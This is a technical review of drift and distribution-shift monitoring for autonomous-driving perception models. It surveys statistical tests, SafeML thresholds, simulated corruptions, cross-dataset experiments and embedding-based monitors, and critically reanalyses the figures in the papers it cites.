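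An ordinary test of this kind is valid for one look at the data, but a monitoring team looks every week. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which are ranges for the true error that hold at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. The team can check as often as it likes without increasing the false-alarm rate. The alarm sounds only when the error has risen by a meaningful amount, so shifts that barely affect performance don't trigger it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem and shows that the expected delay before detection shrinks as the increase in error grows.

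Labeling remains the main expense. Prediction-powered methods reduce it by having another model label a large amount of data and using a small set of human labels to correct that model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to a running average of the error. Its method raises an alarm when that average is too far above the level measured before release, again with a controlled rate of false alarms.

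However, a rise in error doesn't show what to repair. In *What Changed?* (2026), several detectors that monitor a model's errors raised an alarm on a stream in which the inputs had shifted but the correct answer for each input had not. The usual response to such an alarm is to retrain, which was wrong there because there was no new relationship to learn. The conclusion is less clear for a perception model. When night driving doubles, training on more night recordings may well help, even though what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed.

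*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) addresses alarms about expected changes. Its example is a camera that photographs animals. The training set covers both day and night, so a batch of night images differs from it, and an ordinary test raises an alarm every night. The operator wants no alarm when a night batch contains only wolves and owls, but does want one when an owl appears in a daytime batch.

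A context-aware drift test compares the distribution of images given a context C, such as the time or the lighting, instead of the overall distribution. The test ignores differences that a change in context can explain. It also looks only at contexts that occur in the field data, so a batch of night images doesn't count as drift just because it contains no daylight images. For two or three fixed categories, engineers could get the same result by comparing night with night and day with day. The method is useful when the context is continuous or a mixture, such as the angle of the sun combined with rain. The test statistic is a version of MMD that averages, over the contexts in the field data, the distance between the two conditional distributions.

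An ordinary permutation test would fail here because randomly reassigning images to the two datasets destroys the link between dataset and context. Cobb and Van Looveren instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that an image with a given context belongs to the new data, and use those probabilities to reassign the images. The test requires the reference set to include the contexts that occur in the field, a condition called overlap. It also assumes that the context accounts for all differences between the datasets that the operator regards as harmless. If the operator includes light in the context but omits rain, wet weeks can raise alarms.

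The choice of context determines which changes the test can detect. With light as the context, the test would not flag the increase in the share of pedestrians at night from 20% to 40%, even though this increase raises the miss rate from 7.3% to 9.3%. A manufacturer that uses such a test to find new problems therefore has to track the reweighted miss rate separately, to see how much the expected changes worsen detection.

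## Experiments with artificial noise and simulated weather

Adding a known change to driving images is the most direct way to test a drift measure, because the experimenter knows what the measure should detect. A few research groups have done this by damaging real camera images or generating whole scenes in a simulator. Some only checked that a distance grew with the damage, while others also measured how the damage affected a model.

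### Noise on traffic-light images

Khademi and colleagues at Ford tested PSI on images, intending it for offline comparison of development data with data from vehicles. They took video frames from the LISA Traffic Light Dataset, which covers streets in San Diego by day and by night. For each frame, they made a copy with artificial noise and split both versions into red, green and blue channels. They then binned the pixel values of each channel and calculated the PSI between the original and the copy.

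The experiments used three kinds of noise. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel. Speckle noise multiplies the random number by the pixel's value before adding it, so it disturbs bright areas more than dark ones. Salt-and-pepper noise replaces some of the pixels with pure white or pure black.

One experiment used one day frame and one night frame. The team raised the variance of the Gaussian and speckle noise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For salt-and-pepper noise, they varied the share of replaced pixels and the balance between white and black. The PSI mostly rose with the amount of noise in all three channels. With Gaussian noise, it passed 1, four times the level at which lenders consider rebuilding a model, even at small variances in both frames.

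Even the smallest dose of noise above zero was large. The noise function the team used works on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The smallest dose had a variance of 0.1, ten times the function's default, which gives a standard deviation of 0.32, or almost a third of the whole range. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how PSI would respond to the slight extra grain of an ageing sensor.

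In the other experiment, the team added each type of noise at a single level to 10,954 day frames and 11,527 night frames. Gaussian and speckle noise had a variance of 0.1, and salt-and-pepper noise replaced half of all pixels. PSI responded strongly or moderately to Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise. It responded moderately to speckle noise by day and more weakly at night.

Speckle noise scales with pixel brightness, which probably explains the weak response at night. A dark pixel with a value of 0.05 typically changes by only 0.016 under speckle noise of this strength, whereas Gaussian noise changes it by 0.32. Most of a night street is dark, so most pixels stay in or near their original bins. The strong response to salt-and-pepper noise can be checked by hand. If a frame's pixels are spread evenly over ten bins and half of them turn black or white in equal numbers, the eight middle bins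 each fall from 10% to 5%, the two end bins each rise from 10% to 30%, and the PSI is 0.72.

Khademi and colleagues list several weaknesses of the PSI. They know of no reliable way to set a PSI threshold for noise, and they call their labels of high, moderate and low sensitivity ad hoc. The PSI depends on the number of bins, so values from different applications are not directly comparable. Binning also discards where in the image a change occurs, so the PSI is the same whether the noise covers the sky or a traffic light.

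### Each frame against its own copy

A more basic limitation is that the study compared each frame with its own noisy copy, so the scenes were identical and the PSI without noise was exactly zero. A manufacturer's field images show different streets at different times from its development images, so the PSI is above zero even when both sets are clean. The study did not measure this baseline, so it is unclear from the results whether the noise would stand out against ordinary differences between scenes. The dataset contains two separate day sequences, and comparing one with the other, with and without noise on the second, would have been much closer to a fleet comparison.

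The team also did not run a traffic-light detector on the noisy frames, so a PSI of 1 might correspond to many missed red lights or to none. Khademi and colleagues describe exactly how a change in the data relates to a change in performance as the main open question.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, applied eight artificial corruptions at three levels of severity to images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They then tested detectors that combine several camera views into one map seen from above. The table gives the scores of three detectors on the corrupted images as a share of their normal scores, averaged over the three levels.

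| Detector | Brightened | Motion blur | Darkened | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 95% | 63% | 66% | 93% | 45% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 81% | 52% | 49% | 79% | 36% |
| BEVerse (tiny) | 57% | 57% | 13% | 60% | 14% |

Motion blur hardly changed the histogram of pixel values, yet it lowered DETR3D's score by more than a third. Brightening, which raises pixel values, lowered the score by only 5%. A PSI on pixel values would therefore tend to flag brightening and miss motion blur. In principle, it could also miss much more severe changes, since randomly shuffling all the pixels of an image leaves its histogram, and so its PSI, unchanged.

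The table also shows why a given distance between images cannot correspond to a fixed level of safety risk. The same brightened images barely changed DETR3D's score but reduced BEVerse's by 43%. A manufacturer that replaces its perception model would have to work out again which shifts matter, even if the roads and cameras stayed the same.

A second sensor does not always make up for a damaged one. BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, scored 0.714 on normal data. With darkened camera images it scored 0.679, lower than the 0.693 of a version that used lidar alone.

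### SafeML: distances with a decision attached

Acting on a drift distance requires a threshold and a planned response. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure that provides both for classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes.

The procedure starts before release, when engineers train a classifier on data whose labels they trust and check that it is accurate enough. They then store the cumulative distribution of every feature for every class, which gives them, for example, a record of what 60 km/h signs looked like in training.

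In operation, the system collects inputs in a buffer until it has enough for a comparison. Because these inputs are unlabelled, the system groups them by the class the classifier predicts. It then measures the distance between the buffered inputs in each class and the training data for that class, using Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Wasserstein or a related distance. If the classifier mistakes an 80 km/h sign for a 60 km/h sign, the image is grouped with the 60 km/h signs, from which it should differ noticeably.

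If the distance is below the threshold, the system accepts the classifier's answers and stores a report. If it is slightly above, the system collects more data. If it is far above, the system treats the inputs as unlike anything in training and passes the decision to a human.

In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2021), Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues tested a version for images on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. They treated each pixel in each colour channel as a feature, which gives 2,700 features for an image of 30 by 30 pixels, and set the buffer to 15 images. They also added a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the measured one, and ignored distances that chance could easily explain.

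The researchers used the distances to estimate the classifier's accuracy on five kinds of sign that matter for safety, and the Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate for three of them. They acknowledge that the method may react too late to a sudden shift because the buffer takes time to fill. This delay would matter little in a monthly comparison of fleet data, where the buffer could hold thousands of signs. Comparing images pixel by pixel is a more serious problem for fleet data, because it works only if every sign fills the same part of its picture.

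### Choosing a sample size and a threshold

The early SafeML papers left the buffer size and the thresholds to expert judgement. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for calculating them.

They chose the buffer size with a power analysis, which gives the number of samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. The largest result was 91 samples. They multiplied it by 1.3 as a margin to get about 120, which matched four seconds of simulation at 30 frames a second. However, 120 consecutive frames contain less information than the calculation assumes because they are strongly correlated.

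To set the threshold, they ran the trained classifier on labelled test data and measured how far each misclassified case lay from a sample of the training data. The average distance was the starting threshold. They then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and counted true and false alarms at each step.

In the main experiment, a classifier had to recognise driving style from the behaviour of a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The experiment did not involve perception. A "safe" driver stayed 30% below the speed limit, obeyed every sign and kept five metres from other cars. A "moderate" driver drove at the limit and ignored half the signs. A "dangerous" driver went 30% over the limit, ignored every sign and kept no distance. Farhad and colleagues chose these profiles only as a plausible source of correct labels, so the experiment tests the monitoring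 procedure and its results do not carry over to cameras.

Misclassified cases lay farther from the training data than correctly classified ones. The table shows the average distances for the simplest of three classifiers, which labels each case by looking up the most similar training cases.

| Distance | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises | 1,570 | 5,743 | 3.7 |
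| Anderson–Darling | 8.6 | 35.4 | 4.1 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.019 | 0.083 | 4.3 |
| Wasserstein | 0.000032 | 0.000143 | 4.5 |

For the other two classifiers, the ratios were roughly three to five. The pattern also held when the researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the smaller number of mistakes does not explain it.

For batches of 120 frames, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold was 0.087, close to the 0.083 in the table, but the Cramér–von Mises threshold was 388, about a fifteenth of the value in the table. The likely reason is that, unlike the other two statistics, Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling grow with the number of samples. Their thresholds therefore hold for only one batch size, which is a practical problem because fleet data rarely arrives in batches of equal size.

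Turning distances into alarms was harder. The team counted an alarm as correct if the classifier was wrong on all 120 frames of a batch, and as false if the classifier was right on 80% of them. This leaves out batches in between, such as those with half the answers wrong, where a monitor would be most useful. Even so, the results were mixed. For the moderate driver, the team found a workable threshold for every distance except Kolmogorov–Smirnov. For the dangerous driver, the ratio of true to false alarms was much worse, which makes the monitor a poor basis for a safety function. Two other simulated towns gave similar results.

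The same paper also tested traffic signs. The sign classifier was 99.73% accurate and made too few mistakes to study, so the researchers treated one kind of sign as unknown to it. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and most of the remaining mistakes were images of the unknown sign. When the researchers calculated distances from the network's last layer instead of from raw pixels, a suitable threshold completely separated the right answers from the wrong ones. The test resembles the arrival of electric scooters as a new class. This is an easier case than gradual damage to familiar signs, because the classifier is bound to be wrong on every image of a new class.

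In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) added artificial fog and frost to images of traffic signs, which lowered a classifier's accuracy from 99.6% on validation data to about 64%. With the thresholds from the earlier paper, the Cramér–von Mises distance rejected no batches and missed 104 bad ones, while the Wasserstein distance rejected 517 batches, 353 of them wrongly. Even after the team adjusted the thresholds to the task, every distance missed at least 100 bad batches.

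The 2023 paper replaced the fixed threshold with a curve that relates a batch's distance to its expected error rate. The team fitted the curve to batches with known shares of wrongly classified images, from none to all. On images with the same fog and frost used to fit the curve, and with a cut-off at an error rate of 40%, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15 that it should have rejected. With a cut-off of 50%, 5 of its 13 rejections were wrong on images with two kinds of blur, compared with none of 11 on fog and frost. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a curve fitted to one kind of image damage is less reliable on another.

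*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a model of the whole vehicle. In its simulation, automated cars follow a human-driven lead car and read speed-limit signs. SafeML compares each sign image with the training data in each colour channel and marks the image as unreliable if the p-value in any channel is 0.01 or less. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, combines this result with speed, spacing and sensor quality. An unreliable image makes the cars fall back to a simpler form of cruise control. With a 1% false-alarm rate in each of the three channels, up to 3% of normal signs could trigger that fallback, which is a lot for a car that passes dozens of signs on a trip. Such a rate is less of a problem in an offline comparison, where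 a false alarm takes up an engineer's time but does not change how a car drives.

### Simulated light, weather and damaged signs

Several studies in CARLA measure a perception model directly, unlike the SafeML experiment with driving styles. The simulator is attractive because it provides the ground truth automatically. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection...* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with supervision from Volvo Cars, describes a set-up that collected 2,300 images in 40 minutes and labelled them in two minutes.

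The most-cited figure for lost accuracy comes from a University of Siegen paper, *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024). Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues trained the object detector YOLO on 1,613 simulated images of speed-limit and stop signs in normal conditions. They then created drifted images by changing the sun's position, adding rain and fog, and rotating the signs by hand. They trained a second detector, which they called the fusion model, on both normal and drifted images.

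| Detector and measure | Validation images | Drifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training, precision | 0.990 | 0.583 |
| Normal training, recall | 0.992 | 0.556 |
| Fusion model, precision | 0.983 | 0.975 |
| Fusion model, recall | 0.980 | 0.969 |

Precision is the share of reported signs that are correct, and recall is the share of actual signs that the detector finds. The group later described the result as a loss of almost 40% in accuracy, but in the table, precision fell by 41 percentage points and recall by 44.

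That figure comes from a test set of only 32 samples, four for each of eight signs. If each sample contains one sign, a recall of 0.556 has a 95% range of roughly 0.38 to 0.73. The loss is real, but its size is uncertain. The normal score may also be too high, because the team mirrored, blurred and rotated images to enlarge the dataset before splitting it into training and validation sets, so versions of the same picture may have ended up in both. At least one of the first detector's mean average precision scores on the drifted images must also be wrong, because it scored 0.380 under a lenient rule for matching boxes and 0.400 under a stricter one, and a stricter rule should never give a higher score.

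In a larger test, Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving*, ran YOLO on 600 drifted images with altered shapes, altered daylight and Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell from 99% to 81%, less than half the loss in the previous test, although the simulator, the signs and the detector family were the same. The effect of drift evidently depends on which changes researchers choose and how strong they make them, so one experiment cannot establish a single figure for it.

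The 2025 study also tried an alarm that needs neither ground truth nor a reference set. YOLO finds and classifies a sign, and a second, slower network classifies the same image crop. If the two disagree, the system enters a safe state. Of the 600 drifted images, the second network classified 571 correctly and YOLO 488. According to the paper, the two disagreed on 120 images, and both failed on only two. These counts are not quite consistent, because the second network reportedly corrected 105 of YOLO's 112 errors, which would leave seven images that both got wrong.

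Disagreement could serve as a drift measure for a whole fleet. Two networks can only disagree if at least one of them is wrong, and on normal images their error rates were 1.0% and 0.6%, so they disagreed on at most 1.6% of signs. A rise towards 20% would be easy to see in field data without labelling any images. However, the second network only receives signs that YOLO has found, so a sign that YOLO misses causes no disagreement. Both networks also learned from the same images, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes.

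Few experiments examine how drift affects the car's movement. *Integration of Computer Vision with Adaptive Control for Autonomous Driving Using ADORE* (2025), also from Siegen, connected a detector to software that controls a simulated vehicle.

The ADORE study reports that the car adapted to speed limits and obstacles in both clear and drifted weather. This was a single simulated test case, but it measured the vehicle's behavior, which a detector's score does not. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied CARLA's weather parameters for a car approaching a stop sign, at three levels of occlusion, to find which ones most affect detection.

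### Distance in the detector's own features

Chen and Wang tested whether an image's distance from the training data could predict a detector's errors. They trained a small version of YOLO on 32,608 CARLA images from seven maps. For each new image, they measured the Euclidean distance from the detector's internal features to the centre of the training data. This adds little computation because the detector already computes these features.

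The experiments used Gaussian noise and mosaic noise, which turns parts of the picture into blocks, at more than 20 strengths. The error measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detected and true objects divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. IoU fell as the distance grew, for both kinds of noise and in every simulated town.

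However, the curves differed. Gaussian noise generally reduced performance more than mosaic noise, especially at shorter distances, and the slopes varied between towns. Engineers therefore cannot determine the loss of performance from the distance alone.

Clean images from Town10, the simulated downtown used as the reference, had distances of about 180 to 200. Clean images from other towns had distances between 220 and 260, and unrelated photographs, such as pictures of animals, between 260 and 280. Chen and Wang proposed a threshold of about 240, the middle of the range for the other towns. The monitor would therefore reject many clean images of ordinary streets, although the thesis describes a detector trained on seven maps.

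To check the threshold, Chen and Wang took noisy images with distances between 235 and 245 and removed those that the monitor flagged. The mean IoU rose from 0.0284 to 0.0354, which they report as a 24.6% improvement. Both values are close to zero, so the detector failed almost completely in both cases. Removing the worst images also raises the average without making the detector any better. The steady fall of IoU with distance is better evidence, though the thesis shows it for noise in a simulator. Chen and Wang did no tests on real roads, and they warn that a strict threshold could filter out the slightly unusual images that are common in practice.

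### From artificial shifts to real ones

The realism of artificial image damage depends on the formula used to create it. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that the fog in common robustness benchmarks is usually a simplified approximation with a fixed set of strengths. Driving simulations more often model fog physically, so that it depends on distance, density and visibility. This matters for driving because real fog hides distant pedestrians long before near ones, an effect that an even grey veil over the whole image doesn't reproduce.

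*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared model performance on artificial corruptions with performance on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, and found a very strong correlation. The paper concludes that researchers do not need to collect shifted images. That may be right for choosing between models, since those that perform well on artificial corruptions also tend to perform well in real weather. But a manufacturer monitoring its cars cannot use this correlation to find out how much fog they met last month, or how many pedestrians they missed in it.

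In all these experiments, the researchers know the cause of every change, can increase its strength step by step, and can hold everything else constant, which is never possible in a real winter. Artificial shifts are therefore well suited to finding changes that a measure misses, as PSI does with motion blur, and to estimating how often it detects a given change.

These experiments are limited to shifts that somebody thought of beforehand. The fusion model from Siegen recovered almost all of its lost precision because it had trained on the same kinds of drift that were in the test. Hossain and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that the drift they assumed cannot guarantee robust performance on real roads. Someone building a simulated test set before electric scooters became common would have had no reason to include them.

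## Comparisons between real driving datasets

Researchers can use public driving datasets to test drift measures on real rather than simulated changes. They train a model on one dataset, which stands in for the development data, and use another from a different city, country, season or set of sensors as the field data. Both datasets come with labels, which recordings from customers' cars usually lack. Researchers can therefore calculate the distance between the datasets from the images alone, measure the model's errors with the labels, and check whether the distance predicts the errors.

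Most of this work uses the same few datasets. KITTI consists of daytime drives in and around Karlsruhe, and Cityscapes covers several German cities. BDD100K (BDD) comes from the United States and includes night and bad weather. The robotaxi company Waymo has released a large dataset from its cars.

### What a change of dataset costs

In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained two standard object detectors to find vehicles and pedestrians, once on KITTI and once on BDD, and tested each trained version on three datasets. The table gives mAP in percent.

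| Detector | Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 66.0 | 44.8 | 44.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD | 42.7 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| RetinaNet | KITTI | 60.6 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| RetinaNet | BDD | 43.9 | 65.5 | 49.2 |

Every detector scored best on the dataset it was trained on and lost 5 to 22 points on the others. These losses remained even though the researchers had merged the datasets' object classes, removed very small objects and added random fog, snow and rain during training. Between BDD and Waymo, Faster R-CNN lost 5 points and RetinaNet 16, so the loss depended on the detector as well as the images, as it did with artificial brightening.

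The loss also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) tested detectors on many pairs of driving and general-purpose datasets. Detectors trained on Cityscapes transferred best, with an average mAP of 0.287, yet Cityscapes was the hardest dataset for detectors trained elsewhere, with an average of 0.115. The paper attributes this asymmetry to labelling policy, object sizes and biases learned from the training set. A symmetric measure such as PSI cannot reproduce it.

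Splitting a single dataset by conditions removes many of these complications, because the cameras and labelling rules stay the same. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) built five training sets of 40,000 BDD images with different shares of night images and tested the resulting detectors only at night. The detector trained without night images reached an mAP of 31.8%, and the one trained on equal numbers of day and night images reached 45.5%. The first 5,000 night images raised mAP by 10 points, and the next 15,000 added less than 4. Drift towards a condition missing from the development data is therefore likely to matter more than an equal rise in a condition the data already covers.

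In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) split the OpenLane dataset by scene, weather and time of day. For each split, they trained a lane detector on the largest subset and measured its F1 score on the others.

| Training subset | F1 on new data of the same kind | F1 under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Residential areas | 0.60 | Motorway 0.60, suburbs 0.57, city 0.41, car parks 0.37 |
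| Clear weather | 0.61 | Fog 0.63, cloudy 0.55, overcast 0.54, rain 0.47 |
| Daytime | 0.63 | Night 0.61, dawn and dusk 0.56 |

The lane detector did slightly better in fog than in clear weather, although fog changes an image at least as visibly as an overcast sky does. Night lowered its score by only two hundredths, but lowered the score of Xu's object detector by nearly a third. One possible reason is that headlights light up reflective lane paint but leave a pedestrian at the roadside dark. The same field data can harm one part of the perception system without harming another.

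The effect of sensors is harder to study in public data because sensors rarely change without other conditions changing too. *3DLabelProp* (2025) divides the differences between lidar datasets into appearance, scene and sensor. Its example of appearance is trucks, which look different in a German dataset and an American one. The effect of the sensor is easiest to see in PandaSet, where two lidars scanned the same street at the same moment. *GBlobs* (2025) reports that each type of lidar samples its surroundings in its own pattern, which biases a detector towards the lidar it was trained on. It also reports that detectors did poorly when moved between four driving datasets. For cameras, *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz et al., 2025) used the CARLA simulator to compare the camera positions of a subcompact car and a sport utility vehicle in otherwise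 matching conditions. Detectors that locate objects in three dimensions lost significant accuracy, and how much depended on their architecture. The same shift occurs when a manufacturer uses one perception model in several car models.

Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without new labels. *MonoCT* (2025) used KITTI images, but not their labels, to adapt detectors that estimate distance from a single camera. The adapted detectors located cars in a top-down view with at least 83% of the accuracy of detectors trained with the KITTI labels.

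### Reconstruction quality as a drift measure

In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (TU Braunschweig and Volkswagen, 2020), Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues proposed a drift measure for comparing batches of driving images. The monitored model performs semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Its score is the mIoU, the intersection over union of predicted and true pixels, averaged over the classes.

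The measure relies on a separate network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a summary with about one number for every 96 in the original, then rebuilds the image from that summary. The autoencoder learns by comparing its output with its input, so it needs no labels, and it trains on the same images as the segmentation model. It should then rebuild familiar kinds of street well and unfamiliar ones badly.

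The quality of each rebuilt image is its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error)

A PSNR of 29.6 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels out of 255, and 20.1 dB to about 25 levels. Before release, engineers calculate the PSNR of every training image and store a histogram of the values. Later they do the same for a batch of new images. The domain mismatch (DM) is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, between the two histograms, measured in decibels.

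The researchers trained one pair of networks on Cityscapes and another on BDD. The table omits two rows, one for each pair run on the other dataset's training images, because they closely resemble the rows for the validation images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean PSNR (dB) | DM (dB) | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, training images | 29.55 | 0 | 81.2% |
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, validation images | 28.24 | 1.31 | 66.7% |
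| Cityscapes | BDD, validation images | 21.26 | 8.29 | 26.7% |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 20.13 | 9.41 | 51.1% |
| BDD | BDD, training images | 25.87 | 0 | 53.8% |
| BDD | BDD, validation images | 25.37 | 0.51 | 49.0% |
| BDD | Cityscapes, validation images | 25.13 | 0.74 | 43.9% |
| BDD | KITTI | 22.10 | 3.77 | 44.1% |

Kendall's τ measures how closely the order of the distances matches the order of the losses. It is the number of dataset pairs that the two rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It was 0.6 for the networks trained on Cityscapes and 0.8 for those trained on BDD.

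These values are based on five datasets, one of which is the training set. Its distance and loss are both zero by construction, so distance and loss automatically agree on the order of the four pairs, out of ten, that include it. Without the training set, τ falls to 0.33 and 0.67. A random ordering of the remaining four datasets would give values at least this high 38% and 17% of the time, respectively.

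Löhdefink and colleagues also proposed a threshold of twice the DM of the validation set, which is 2.62 dB for Cityscapes and 1.02 dB for BDD. They treat data above the threshold as outside the domain, and below it they expect larger distances to correspond to larger losses. With the networks trained on Cityscapes, the threshold correctly rejects BDD and KITTI, although KITTI has the larger distance and by far the smaller loss. With the networks trained on BDD, it accepts Cityscapes and rejects KITTI, yet the segmentation model scored almost the same on both (43.9% and 44.1%). An engineer using this threshold would therefore investigate KITTI but ignore a nearly equal loss on Cityscapes.

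The researchers expected the earth mover's distance to be more robust than comparing average PSNR values. In all eight comparisons in the paper, however, DM equals the difference between the two averages to within 0.01 dB. This happens when the whole histogram moves in one direction. The earth mover's distance would add information if the field data contained both easier and harder images than the development data, for example more empty motorway and more night driving, because the two changes could then cancel in the average.

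Autoencoders may also work better with narrow development data than with varied data. The one trained on BDD, which has varied weather and light, reconstructed Cityscapes images almost as well as new BDD images. In *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simpler autoencoder trained on 11,000 BDD images taken on clear days. Its reconstruction errors were only marginally higher for night images than for clear-day images.

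Their own method did better. They trained a network to tell every training image apart from every other, which places similar images close together, and described the training set by the average and spread of its embeddings. Night images were farthest from clear BDD days, followed by daytime images in bad weather. KITTI was closer than either, so by this measure clear German days differ less from clear American days than rainy or snowy American days do. The distance also correlated with a segmentation model's errors on 215 images, but with a lot of scatter, possibly because some night streets are much better lit than others.

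### Embeddings from general-purpose vision models

Vision foundation models are large networks trained on huge, varied collections of images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) used four of them to turn images into embeddings, then fitted density models to the embeddings of the Cityscapes training images. A density model estimates how common an embedding is in its training data, so a low density marks an unusual image. Normalizing flows worked best. They learn a reversible transformation from the embeddings to a simple bell-shaped distribution whose density is easy to calculate.

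The threshold accepts 95% of the Cityscapes validation images as normal, so the rate of false alarms is 5% throughout. The false positive rate in the table is the share of shifted images that are also accepted as normal, which means it measures missed shifts. Both columns use a normalizing flow. Grounding DINO is a model trained to find objects from a text description, and CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions.

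| Shifted images | Missed with Grounding DINO (SwinB version) | Missed with CLIP (RN50x64 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial fog, light | 36% | 67% |
| Artificial fog, dense | 0% | 21% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% |
| Artificial rain | 0% | 4% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

With Grounding DINO embeddings, the monitor detected nearly all of the artificial rain but missed more than a third of the real rain. Keser and colleagues explain that the artificial rain looks like drops on the lens, while the real rain is in the scene. Testing the monitor only on artificial rain would therefore have given a manufacturer far too much confidence in it. With CLIP embeddings, it missed less of the real rain but far more of the night images, so the choice of embedding determines which changes the monitor detects.

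The real images come from ACDC, which also differs from Cityscapes in its streets and cameras, so the monitor may have partly detected the change of dataset. Testing the monitor on clear-weather images from the ACDC cars would show how large this effect is.

To check whether the unusual images were also harder, the researchers used the Indian Driving Dataset to test segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. One model reached an mIoU of 43.6% on all the test images, 44.7% on the three quarters closest to Cityscapes, 46.9% on the closest half, and 49.4% on the closest quarter. Two other models improved by 4 to 5 points in the same way. The density model had no access to the segmentation models, so the result links distance in a general embedding to errors in a separate network. But the gain was under 6 points even on the closest quarter, and images of simple, open roads might be both closer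 to Cityscapes and easier for any model.

### From single images to a whole dataset

A density model scores one image at a time, but engineers can use it to measure drift across a dataset by comparing the share of unusual images in the field data with the share in the reference set. In Keser's set-up, 5% of normal images fall below the threshold and are flagged as unusual. Suppose that a tenth of the field images show real rain. Grounding DINO flags 65% of such images, so the share of flagged images would rise to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 65%, or 11%. About 110 independent images are enough to detect this rise with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The monitor can therefore work well as a measure of drift across a fleet, even though it misses about a third of rainy images and would be a poor safeguard for a single car.

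The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the share of rainy images from the share of flagged ones, like the calculation that recovered the share of cyclists from a detector's imperfect counts. If 11% of the images are flagged and rain is the only thing that has changed, rainy images make up a tenth of the data. If the cameras have changed as well, this estimate is wrong.

Counting flagged images discards most of the information in the scores. Engineers can instead compare the full score distributions, as Löhdefink and colleagues do with PSNR, or skip the scores and apply the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the embeddings. MMD can detect a change in the mixture of images even when the individual images stay familiar. The share of flagged images may not change in that case, for the same reason that an on-board monitor misses an increase in cyclists. A one-sided threshold also overlooks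 field data that has become more uniform than the development data, such as recordings from a summer of motorway driving.

### Distances without drift

SafeML, which compares each predicted class with its training data, has also been tested on real driving images. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist used nuImages, a dataset of 93,000 labelled street images from the makers of nuScenes. They cut out the labelled objects and trained a classifier to sort them into 23 classes. Because the public test images have no labels, they split the validation images at random and used one half as field data. They calculated five statistical distances between the training and field images of each class.

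The classifier's average accuracy on the test images was 91%. Its accuracy was 76% for movable barriers and between 86% and 98% for every other class. The barriers also had an unusually large statistical distance, which Bergler and colleagues attribute to the variety of objects that share this label. They report that accuracy falls as statistical distance grows, and conclude that SafeML works on complex driving data and could detect drift early.

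The experiment contains no drift, because a random half of the validation images has the same mixture of cities, weather and cameras as the other half. The correlation is across classes at one point in time, so it supports the claim that classes whose test images lie far from their training images are harder to classify. The experiment does not test whether accuracy falls when the images of one class change over time.

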